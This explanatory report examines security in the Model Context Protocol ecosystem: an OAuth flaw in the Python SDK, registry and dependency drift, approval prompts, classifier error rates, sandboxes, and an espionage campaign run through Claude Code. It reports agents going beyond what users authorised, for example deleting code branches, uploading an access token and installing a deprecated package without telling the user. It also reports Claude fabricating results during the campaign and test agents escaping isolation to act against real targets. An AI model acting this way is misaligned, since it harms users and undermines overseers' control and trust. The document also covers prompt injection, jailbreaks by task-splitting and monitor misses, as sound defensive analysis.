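A mistake in a shared software kit can affect every application built with it. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes one in the official Python kit for building MCP hosts and servers. When a host needs to sign in, it gets the authorisation server's details from the tool server, and the kit did not always check them. A malicious weather server could send the user to their company's genuine sign-in page, so that nothing looked wrong, but give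 its own address for the next step. The host would then send the attacker the temporary code, its own long-lived password and the one-time proof key that is supposed to make a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could get a real access token. Cycode, which reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test.

The flaw affects hosts that connect to remote servers through the kit's sign-in components, but not local connections or servers built with the kit. The maintainers rate its severity 6.5 out of 10 when a person has to sign in and 7.5 when programs sign in by themselves. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released in September 2026, contain the fix. According to the official advisory, for the two components that work without a person, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the correct authorisation server. In version 1.30.0, the reminder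 to pass this setting is a type of warning that Python hides by default.

The weakness was public well before the fix. *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, by the security tester Elliot Belt, described what appears to be the same problem earlier in 2026. Anthropic's disclosure programme confirmed Belt's analysis but closed his report as a duplicate, and no patch existed when he published. On 31 July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* also noted that version 1.29.0 did not check the authorisation server's identity.

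GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists seven other flaws in the same kit from 2025 and 2026. One let a server make the host read a file on the user's computer while checking the format of a tool's result. Users can't easily protect themselves from such flaws, because an application doesn't normally show which version of the kit it contains.

Server developers also have to keep up with changing sign-in rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) uses the official changelogs to trace five stages in how MCP handles sign-in, and older servers may have fallen behind. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (Censys, 2026) found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the internet in late April and notes that many servers run without sign-in. Open access is fine for a public weather service but not for a company database.

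### Publication and review

Almost anyone can publish a tool server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) names six registries, which are catalogues of servers, and counts thousands of servers contributed by the community. A listing may mean only that someone filled in a form. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* describes a test in which nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review and only GitHub's registry blocked it. The page doesn't say what happened at the remaining marketplace and gives few details of the test, but the result is a good reason not to treat a listing as evidence that a server is safe.

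OX has also surveyed 15,465 entries from the official MCP registry, GitHub's registry, and the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company looked up the 5,095 different hostnames in these entries. Nearly 16% led to machines outside the United States, including some in Russia and China, and over 2% did not lead to any machine.

A foreign address matters to a company that has promised to keep its data in one country, but it is not a security flaw. MCP has no setting for keeping data in one country. The published findings cover the servers' addresses, but not the quality of their code or how many people use each one. A server may appear in more than one registry, so there may be fewer than 15,465 servers.

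A place in Anthropic's directory or OpenAI's Verified badge can suggest that the assistant's maker has looked at a connector, but neither guarantees how the connector will behave later. A reviewer can read a remote server's tool definitions and try its tools. The code stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can change it without publishing anything. An earlier check is therefore little evidence about a tool added afterward, unless the company repeats the check.

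Even a careful review of a connector might miss the other companies it relies on. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service to answer requests. A company that has approved Claude for confidential data might not realise that a search through a connector sends some of it to another model. Anthropic warns that connected services process data on their own systems and under their own rules.

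### The dispute over local servers

Installing a local server often means adding a few lines to the host's settings. Here is an example with an invented calendar server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "calendar": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "calendar-server"]
    }
  }
}
```

`npx` downloads a program, such as a tool server, from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and runs it. According to Archestra's *npx MCP server install is not installation*, `npx` usually picks the latest version and doesn't check a signature, and the program can use the credentials stored in the user's account. Anyone who gains control of the package can therefore run new code on the user's computer the next time the host starts the server.

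In April 2026, OX claimed to have found a "critical, systemic" vulnerability in how the official MCP kits start local servers. The kits run whatever command the settings contain. If an attacker replaced `npx` in the example with a command that deletes files, the kit would run that too. Anthropic replied that this is expected behaviour. LangChain and FastMCP, two projects that help developers build AI software, also told OX that it was by design.

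The disagreement is largely about who should check the command. The setting exists to run commands that the user writes, but it becomes dangerous when an application lets someone else supply them. For example, if a web application lets visitors add tool servers through a form and passes their text to the kit unchecked, a visitor can run any program on the company's machine. OX says that Langflow, GPT Researcher and Letta, three open-source AI projects, were vulnerable to this. It also reports that attackers could take over the code editor Windsurf without the user clicking anything, while GitHub Copilot displayed a warning.

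The difference between Windsurf and Copilot supports Anthropic's position, because it shows that a host can add protection without changing the protocol. OX can reply that too many developers failed to add it. It reports more than 30 coordinated disclosures, which led to at least ten officially numbered vulnerabilities. A safer default in the kits would take less work than repairing some 200 open-source projects separately. However, a list of permitted programs would not solve the problem by itself. If the list included `npx`, an attacker could still use it to download a harmful package.

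Anthropic is probably right that the behavior OX reported is a feature, but OX has shown that it is easy to misuse. The scale of the danger is much less certain. TechRadar's *'This is not a traditional coding error'* repeats OX's figures of 150 million downloads and more than 200,000 exposed instances, but downloads include repeat installations, and a user who writes their own settings isn't exposed in the same way as a public web application that accepts settings from strangers.

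### Connectors that change after approval

In July 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, a Russian news report, claimed in its headline that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. The claim comes from PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which found something broader. Between mid-May and the end of June, 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed in any way at all. These were some of the changes:

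| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began to add their own instructions to the model's input | 283 |
| New permissions requested through OAuth | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for changing data | 21 |

At most 3.4% of the connectors requested more access, and that assumes each of the 86 new permissions came from a different connector. The real share is probably lower. In the study's examples, Slack went from 1 permission to 34, Dropbox went from none to 8, and the finance company Brex added 16. If these count towards the total, three connectors account for 57 of the 86.

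The 283 connectors added new instructions just after ChatGPT introduced a field for them. Most developers used the field to help the model work with their connector, but one connector told the model to submit feedback whenever a tool gave a bad result. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could include the user's private data.

PromptArmor says little about its method except that it tracked connectors that were already live. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. The two directories held 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so 2,517 can't be the number that were live at the start. If that figure includes connectors added later, the share of older connectors that changed could be higher than 37%. A change every 9 minutes, the rate given in the title, would add up to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the study's categories total only about 3,900.

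An update to a connector can matter even if it asks for no new permission. If a user has already given a connector full access to their files, its developer can add a tool that deletes files, and the user won't have to sign in again. The Google Drive connector grew from 35 tools to 47, and the number that could destroy data rose from 9 to 16. PromptArmor says that users are rarely notified or asked for consent again, though company administrators can block actions that some ChatGPT apps gain later. Rewriting a tool's description can also affect when the model calls it, or turn an approved definition into a poisoned one.

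### One version number, 15 sets of packages

Local servers can change even when the user tries to prevent it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a case on an administrator's workstation in the lab of Corelight, a network security company. The settings named an exact release of each server, a practice called pinning. The settings stayed the same for five weeks, but one server ran with 15 different sets of packages in that time. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including those for cryptography and sign-in tokens.

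This happened because the launcher controlled the version of the server but not the versions of its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. The server's project had a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any change. The launcher, `uvx`, which downloads and runs Python packages much as `npx` does JavaScript ones, ignored the lock file. It installed the correct release of the server, then downloaded whichever versions of about 60 other packages met the server's general requirements that day.

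The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, but most starts reused an earlier copy of its packages, and `uvx` built a new set only about once every two days. Even infrequent rebuilds can bring in malicious code, because attackers sometimes take over a popular package for a few hours before anyone notices. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages for Python and tried to steal the keys of coding assistants. On Corelight's workstation, infected code would have had access to the firewall and other management systems. Help Net Security doesn't report any malicious code among the packages that changed.

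These results come from one workstation, and the most striking one concerns a single server. Corelight also examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and 23 of them, installed as recommended, could fetch changed dependencies in the same way. The servers weren't a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere. In an example from outside the security industry, a server that connects assistants to the mathematical programming language Lean stopped working in August 2025 after `uvx` fetched a newer dependency. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) shows that the server's developer fixed the problem by requiring one exact version of the MCP kit instead of that version or any later one.

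Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file, starting it directly instead of through `uvx`, and turning off update checks. In 457 starts over two weeks, the packages never changed. But frozen servers also stop receiving security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched, and some of them were relevant to security. Someone therefore has to watch for new flaws and update the lock file.

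### Servers that nobody maintains

A coding agent can install an abandoned server because the server's name was common in the agent's training data. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on a study by Glow Labs, the research team of Glow Security. In one case, an agent had to find a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old example server by Anthropic, which is archived and no longer receives security updates.

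Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its authors advise against using. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the name from memory, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for it. The researchers left out sessions without a deprecated server, so the study doesn't measure how often agents install or suggest one. The problem appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

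Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains a similar problem with other developer tools. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and code examples on the web, while its replacement has only six months' worth, so the old name appears far more often in a model's training data. MCP servers have a shorter history, but Anthropic's examples were among the earliest, so the same explanation plausibly applies.

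The deprecated servers contain four serious flaws that their original authors will not fix. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any other program instead of the browser, although the user approved only web browsing. Glow Labs has not seen anyone exploit this. The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, which again is not a count of users.

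Telling the agent to check first may not help. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The owners can't simply delete the packages either, because npm allows this only if a package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has one owner and isn't a dependency of any other public package. The old GitHub server doesn't qualify, since it had 185,239 downloads in a week and has six owners. A host could refuse to start deprecated servers, but Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen notes that this protects only that host's users.

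When a remote server is abandoned, someone else may be able to take over its address. In OX's survey, 2% of hostnames, more than 100 in total, led nowhere, and some were available to buy. A buyer could set up a server there and receive calls from any host that still has the old address in its settings. Those calls might contain private data or a working access token.

### What the protections fix

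Developers and companies have several ways to reduce these risks, each of which covers only part of the route from author to user.

| Protection | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | A new release of the server doesn't run until someone changes the number | The server's dependencies can still change |
| A lock file with hashes | Every package stays the same, if the launcher uses the file | Old flaws remain until someone updates it |
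| Signing | The user's software can check that a package came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody altered it | The holder can sign harmful code, and a thief can use a stolen key |
| A registry with reviews | It can reject harmful servers and direct users to the maintained one | A user or agent can install a package without going through the registry |
| A gateway between the host and its servers | A company can allow only approved servers and keep a record of calls | It can't inspect the code on a remote server, and a host can start a local server without it |

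Pinning is the easiest of these protections to add. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* shows that it takes only a few characters. In the example above, `calendar-server` would become `calendar-server@1.2.3`. None of these protections would have corrected the sign-in flaw in the Python kit, which had a genuine publisher and a legitimate purpose, and pinning would have kept the faulty version in place.

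People who only use connectors in a chat assistant can't pin a version, because the software runs on the provider's machines. The host could instead save the tool definitions a user approved and ask again whenever one changes. This would catch a new tool for deleting files, but not a change to a tool's code that leaves its definition the same.

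## How well do approval prompts, permissions and sandboxes limit a tool call?

Approval prompts stop few dangerous calls once users accept them out of habit. Permissions and sandboxes don't depend on anyone's attention, but they set broad limits, such as whether an account can send email or which websites a program can contact. An ordinary-looking call with one wrong detail can get past all three.

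### One email, five checks

Suppose an employee asks an assistant, "Email Anna the notes from today's budget review." The contacts list has two Annas, a colleague and a supplier's sales manager. The model picks the wrong one and writes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "anna@supplier.example",
    "subject": "Budget review",
    "body": "Hi Anna, here are today's notes. We can pay the supplier up to £40,000."
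  }
}
```

Five checks could keep the email from reaching the supplier:

| Check | What it works from | When it would stop this email | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own restraint | The conversation, the tool definitions and earlier results | The model notices the two Annas and asks which one | A mistake the model doesn't recognise |
| Administrator policy | The user's role, the app and the type of action | The company has turned off sending | A wrong recipient, if the company allows sending |
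| Approval prompt | The call, as the host displays it | The user reads the address and refuses | Anything the user accepts without reading |
| Account permissions | The access that the account's owner granted | The connection can read email but not send it | Misuse of access the connection does have |
| Sandbox | Files, programs and network addresses | The model tries to send the email with its own code, and the sandbox blocks the mail server | An email sent through a connector |

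The sandbox can't restrict a connector, because the connector's server runs on the provider's machines. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this limit in Cowork, which runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The code can reach only the folders the user has selected, but any connector the user adds lets Claude reach beyond them. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. They now run like any other software the user has installed.

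Administrator policy can also cover less than a company expects. Bold Security's *Account confusion risk in Claude connectors allows corporate data exfiltration* found that a personal Claude account could easily gain access to company data through a connector the company had approved. The administrator had decided which connectors employees could use, but not which Claude accounts could connect through them.

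Keeping sign-in tokens away from the model prevents it from leaking them, but doesn't prevent it from making a mistaken call. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an Anthropic agent, in limited preview, that works while the user is away. When Duet calls a connected app, a separate service adds the sign-in token, so the model never receives it. But if Duet addressed an email to the wrong person, the service would add the token to that call too.

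### How often models hold back

Most of the evidence on models' own restraint comes from cases where it failed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several from the company's internal log. Claude deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

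Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the model was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. The log omits the times Claude stopped and asked, so readers can't tell from it how common the failures are.

A model may show even less restraint when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running a security exercise emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts, as it had little reason to suspect an instruction that the employee had entered. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the rate may not apply to others.

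### Why a host shouldn't trust every label

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises hosts to show which tools the model has, indicate when one runs and ask the user to confirm operations.

If a host asked the user to approve every call, it would interrupt them even for a weather forecast. The host can use labels, which MCP calls annotations, to separate harmless tools from risky ones. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained these annotations in a March blog post. The last column applies them to the email tool.

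| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing | For `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | No |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | No |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows that even a label chosen in good faith can be misleading. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so the developer of an email tool can reasonably mark it as non-destructive. A host that asks for approval only before destructive actions would then send the budget notes without asking, although nobody can take them back.

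A dishonest developer can also label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A host that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools would then run it without asking the user. The specification therefore requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. One reasonable answer is to follow an unknown server's label only when doing so makes the host more cautious.

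A company that runs its own servers has more reason to trust their labels. However, according to the blog post, most hosts treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A user who installs a stranger's server may therefore also be accepting the stranger's judgement of which calls need approval.

According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex uses the labels when deciding whether to ask for confirmation but relies on its sandbox for actual protection.

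### Approval settings in ChatGPT and Claude

According to OpenAI, approval requirements in ChatGPT belong to the connected app, so installing a plugin for budget reports would not remove a prompt that the email app requires. Even if a user approves an email, ChatGPT can't send it if the administrator has blocked that action or the account lacks permission.

Claude used to ask before most actions that changed something. Now its usual default is auto mode, in which a model that classifies actions as safe or risky replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default in August for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose a different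 mode.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Duet asks the user before it sends a potentially sensitive message, makes a payment or deletes information, and for payments it has to ask every time. It may not take some actions, such as trading securities or moving money between bank accounts, even if the user approves them. Help Net Security reports that the prompt for an email shows the recipients and the content, so the employee could notice the supplier's address. But if the software doesn't classify the budget notes as sensitive, the employee may never see a prompt.

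### What "always allow" allows

Many approval prompts let the user accept all later calls of the same kind. OX Security tested this in Claude Code with a malicious tool server. The server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a file of a type that often contains passwords and got it without another prompt.

According to OX's summary in Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow". Anthropic added that the model's ability to detect malicious content is a "best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". OX ran the test with Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer model might refuse the second request, but the permission would still cover it.

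The user in this test probably thought they were approving one file, but the host recorded approval for a kind of action. Someone who chose "always allow" after sending an email to themselves could make the same mistake, because the permission might also cover emails to the supplier. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore advises developers to require a new approval each time an agent needs to go beyond its sandbox, and rejects "allow-once / run-many" as inadequate.

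Broad permissions are common among programmers. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules, for example, let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### How often users simply accept

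Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, and 97% in its figures from August. The company gives no sample size for either. Most commands are safe, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A controlled study provides better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode. The counts in this table follow from Anthropic's figures:

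| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. If every command had needed to pass both checks, 110 dangerous ones would have got through, only six fewer than with auto mode alone.

Testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

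The testers had no files of their own at stake and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to explain fully, but the exact figures may differ in an ordinary workplace.

### What automatic checks miss

The classifier in Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action that existing rules haven't already allowed, and a slower model reconsiders the ones it flags. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

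| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, among 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, among 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data-theft attempts missed, among 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through more dangerous calls. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

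In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the assistant overwrite the project's history. In an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

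The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the results of those calls or Claude's explanations. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and Claude can't persuade it to approve a call. But the classifier also can't check some facts. In the email example, it would receive the word "Anna" and the supplier's address but not the contacts list, so it couldn't tell that there was another Anna.

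Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than the study with paid testers, because it covers only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data, and people may choose different modes for different work.

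Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each on several models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the automatic check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but its models had already resisted nearly every attack without it. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. OpenAI's check stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is therefore stronger evidence for automatic checks in Codex than in Claude Code, although Codex remained easier to attack. OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

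With automatic checks, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

### What a sandbox can hold

A sandbox also reduces prompts, because the host doesn't need to ask about actions that can't reach anything important. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but doesn't describe the sample. The figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

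In the exercise with the ready-made prompt, Claude's judgement did not prevent the theft, but a sandbox could have. Keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the outside address would have worked no matter who had written the instruction. NVIDIA considers three such limits mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to arbitrary websites, changes to files outside the workspace, and changes to configuration files anywhere. The last one matters because hooks and server settings can start programs that run outside the sandbox.

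Every useful sandbox has openings, and an attacker can use them. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request uses the session's own credentials.

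A limit also has to take effect early enough. Outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed project material before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. In one, the project could run its own hook at startup. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for reducing the risk of data theft. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or turns off features such as live web browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. ChatGPT may still follow an instruction that an attacker hides in a document, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

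Losing these features might not matter to a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to analyse confidential contracts, but it would make the assistant much less useful to an employee who wants it to check websites and email the results.

In 2026, Check Point Research found that web-page previews inside ChatGPT could get around the mode's restrictions and potentially expose private data. OpenAI has since added safeguards that prevent this.

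### More approval or fixed limits?

Approval prompts are useful when the user has information the software lacks. If an employee asks an assistant to email Anna and their contacts include two Annas, a sandbox can't determine which one they meant, but the employee can tell from the address. Approval can also catch a problem that nobody foresaw when setting the limits. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration*, a security researcher's post about a code editor, argues that constant prompts train people to click "approve". The researcher still wants users to control steps such as sending an email or deleting a file, with separate settings for each tool.

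Some people supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. This kind of supervision can suit a long programming task, where the user may be able to correct a mistake halfway through, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email.

Fixed limits work as well on the fiftieth call as on the first, and they still hold when an attacker has fooled the user. But someone has to set them up, they block some legitimate work, and the Cowork case shows that a small gap can defeat them. Their benefits have also been measured less. The figures above show how many dangerous commands people and classifiers caught, but they include no comparable measure for sandboxes or account permissions.

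The evidence still favours fixed limits as the main protection against irreversible harm, because people refused so few of the dangerous commands. The testers missed about 83% of them even early in their sessions, so although showing fewer prompts might make users more attentive, it might not help enough. Hosts should therefore keep prompts for actions where the user can easily spot a mistake, and show the details that matter, such as the recipient's full address. An assistant that only needs to prepare emails could save them as drafts and have no permission to send, so that the employee has to send them.

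## How does a new tool change what a model can do, and who tests the result?

A new tool can make an assistant more dangerous even though the model stays the same. A model without network access can describe how to break into a computer but can't do it, while the same model can try if it has a tool that runs commands on a connected machine. A safety test is therefore evidence about a model with the tools it had during the test. Developers choose those tools before release, when they can't know what users will connect later.

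Stein uses the term "action space" for the set of actions that an agent's tools allow. The model largely determines how likely an agent is to attempt something harmful, and the action space determines whether the attempt can have any effect outside the conversation. An agent that can only analyse data might still mislead its user, but it couldn't delete a database.

### Information, action and unattended work

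A tool can give a model new information or let it change something. A host can also let the model keep working while nobody is watching.

| Addition | Example | What the assistant can now do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Web search | Answer questions about recent events | It repeats a false claim from a web page |
| Action | Sending email | Contact people for the user | It sends a private document to the wrong person |
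| Unattended work | A task that runs every night | Continue without new requests | It repeats a mistake many times before anyone notices |

How much an assistant can do unattended depends more on the host's settings than on the tools. With the same email tool, an assistant could send one message after the user approves it, or hundreds overnight if the host never requires approval. Testers therefore need to record those settings as well as the list of tools.

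### One exam, with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, shows how much information tools can add. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from a web page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that summarises Anthropic's tests. The scores for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which copies DeepSeek's own figures.

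| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points |

DeepSeek's model scored higher with tools than Mythos Preview did without them, so access to tools can matter as much as the choice of model. However, each company ran its own test, and DeepSeek didn't specify which tools it used.

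Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, a tool for opening web pages, and a way to run code. It also let the model compress its earlier text every 50,000 tokens and continue for up to three million tokens. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from being allowed to use more tokens rather than from the tools.

A model with a search tool could also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check the transcripts. If the tested model had looked up an answer, Anthropic marked that answer wrong.

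Newer models score higher on the exam. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's figure of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. That figure alone doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The exam also measures only whether a model answers questions correctly, so even a perfect score would show little about how the model would behave with access to someone's email account.

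### What public tool servers let agents do

Stein's study, introduced in the first section, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub, a registry called Smithery and two published lists, and found 73,338 possible tool servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no stars from users, and pages that weren't servers. About a quarter remained, offering some 177,000 tools. A year earlier, there were about 4,900 public tools.

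Most of the shift in downloads towards action tools came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein calls these tools general-purpose because they aren't tied to one service. Their share of all downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and about 94% of general-purpose downloads were of action tools.

A browser tool is harder to test than a single-purpose tool such as `move_meeting`. A tester can list what `move_meeting` does and try each case, but a browser tool can do almost anything a website allows, including downloading a file the user needs or one that contains malicious software. A host can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but it can't block the browser without also losing many useful functions.

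Relatively few action tools support high-stakes occupations, and those that do usually handle less consequential tasks. Some medical tools process images, for example, but Stein found none that authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where the user often can't reverse a payment.

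The download figures have a weakness beyond those mentioned in the first section. Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If someone installed a server with nine action tools and one reading tool, and used it only to read, the study would still count nine uses of action tools.

The study also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026. The trend therefore reflects people choosing different servers, and misses any functions that a server gained or lost over time. PromptArmor's study of connectors suggests that such gains and losses also occur.

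Agents are also helping to build these tools. The share of new servers whose code history showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If people no longer have to write each server by hand, the number of tools can grow faster than anyone can test them. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Island later counted 475,865 tools. Island used a different method, so the two totals can't show how fast the number grew.

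### A spying campaign built from existing programs

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of spies using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

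The attackers wrote little new hacking software and mostly used open-source programs that security professionals use to test their own systems. Most of their custom work was connecting Claude to these programs through MCP servers, which let it run commands on other machines, control a browser and check whether an attack had worked. Without these connections, Claude could have given advice, but a person would have had to carry out each step.

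The attackers also had to get past Claude's training, so they claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude received each task without the wider context. Many of these steps could have passed a safety test that checked one call at a time.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to begin an attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

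Claude also made the attackers' work harder by inventing results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which can observe only how people use its own models. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, describes the campaign in similar terms, but its entry appears to be based on Anthropic's report, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

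### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that agents in cybersecurity tests had acted against real companies or people that nobody had asked them to attack. The access that made this possible differed in each case.

| Tests run by | How the agents reached the internet | Did the testers intend them to have access? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited a previously unknown flaw in an isolated test environment | No |
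| Anthropic and its partner Irregular | Someone had left a connection open by mistake | No |
| AISI | AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download programs | Yes, but not for contacting strangers |

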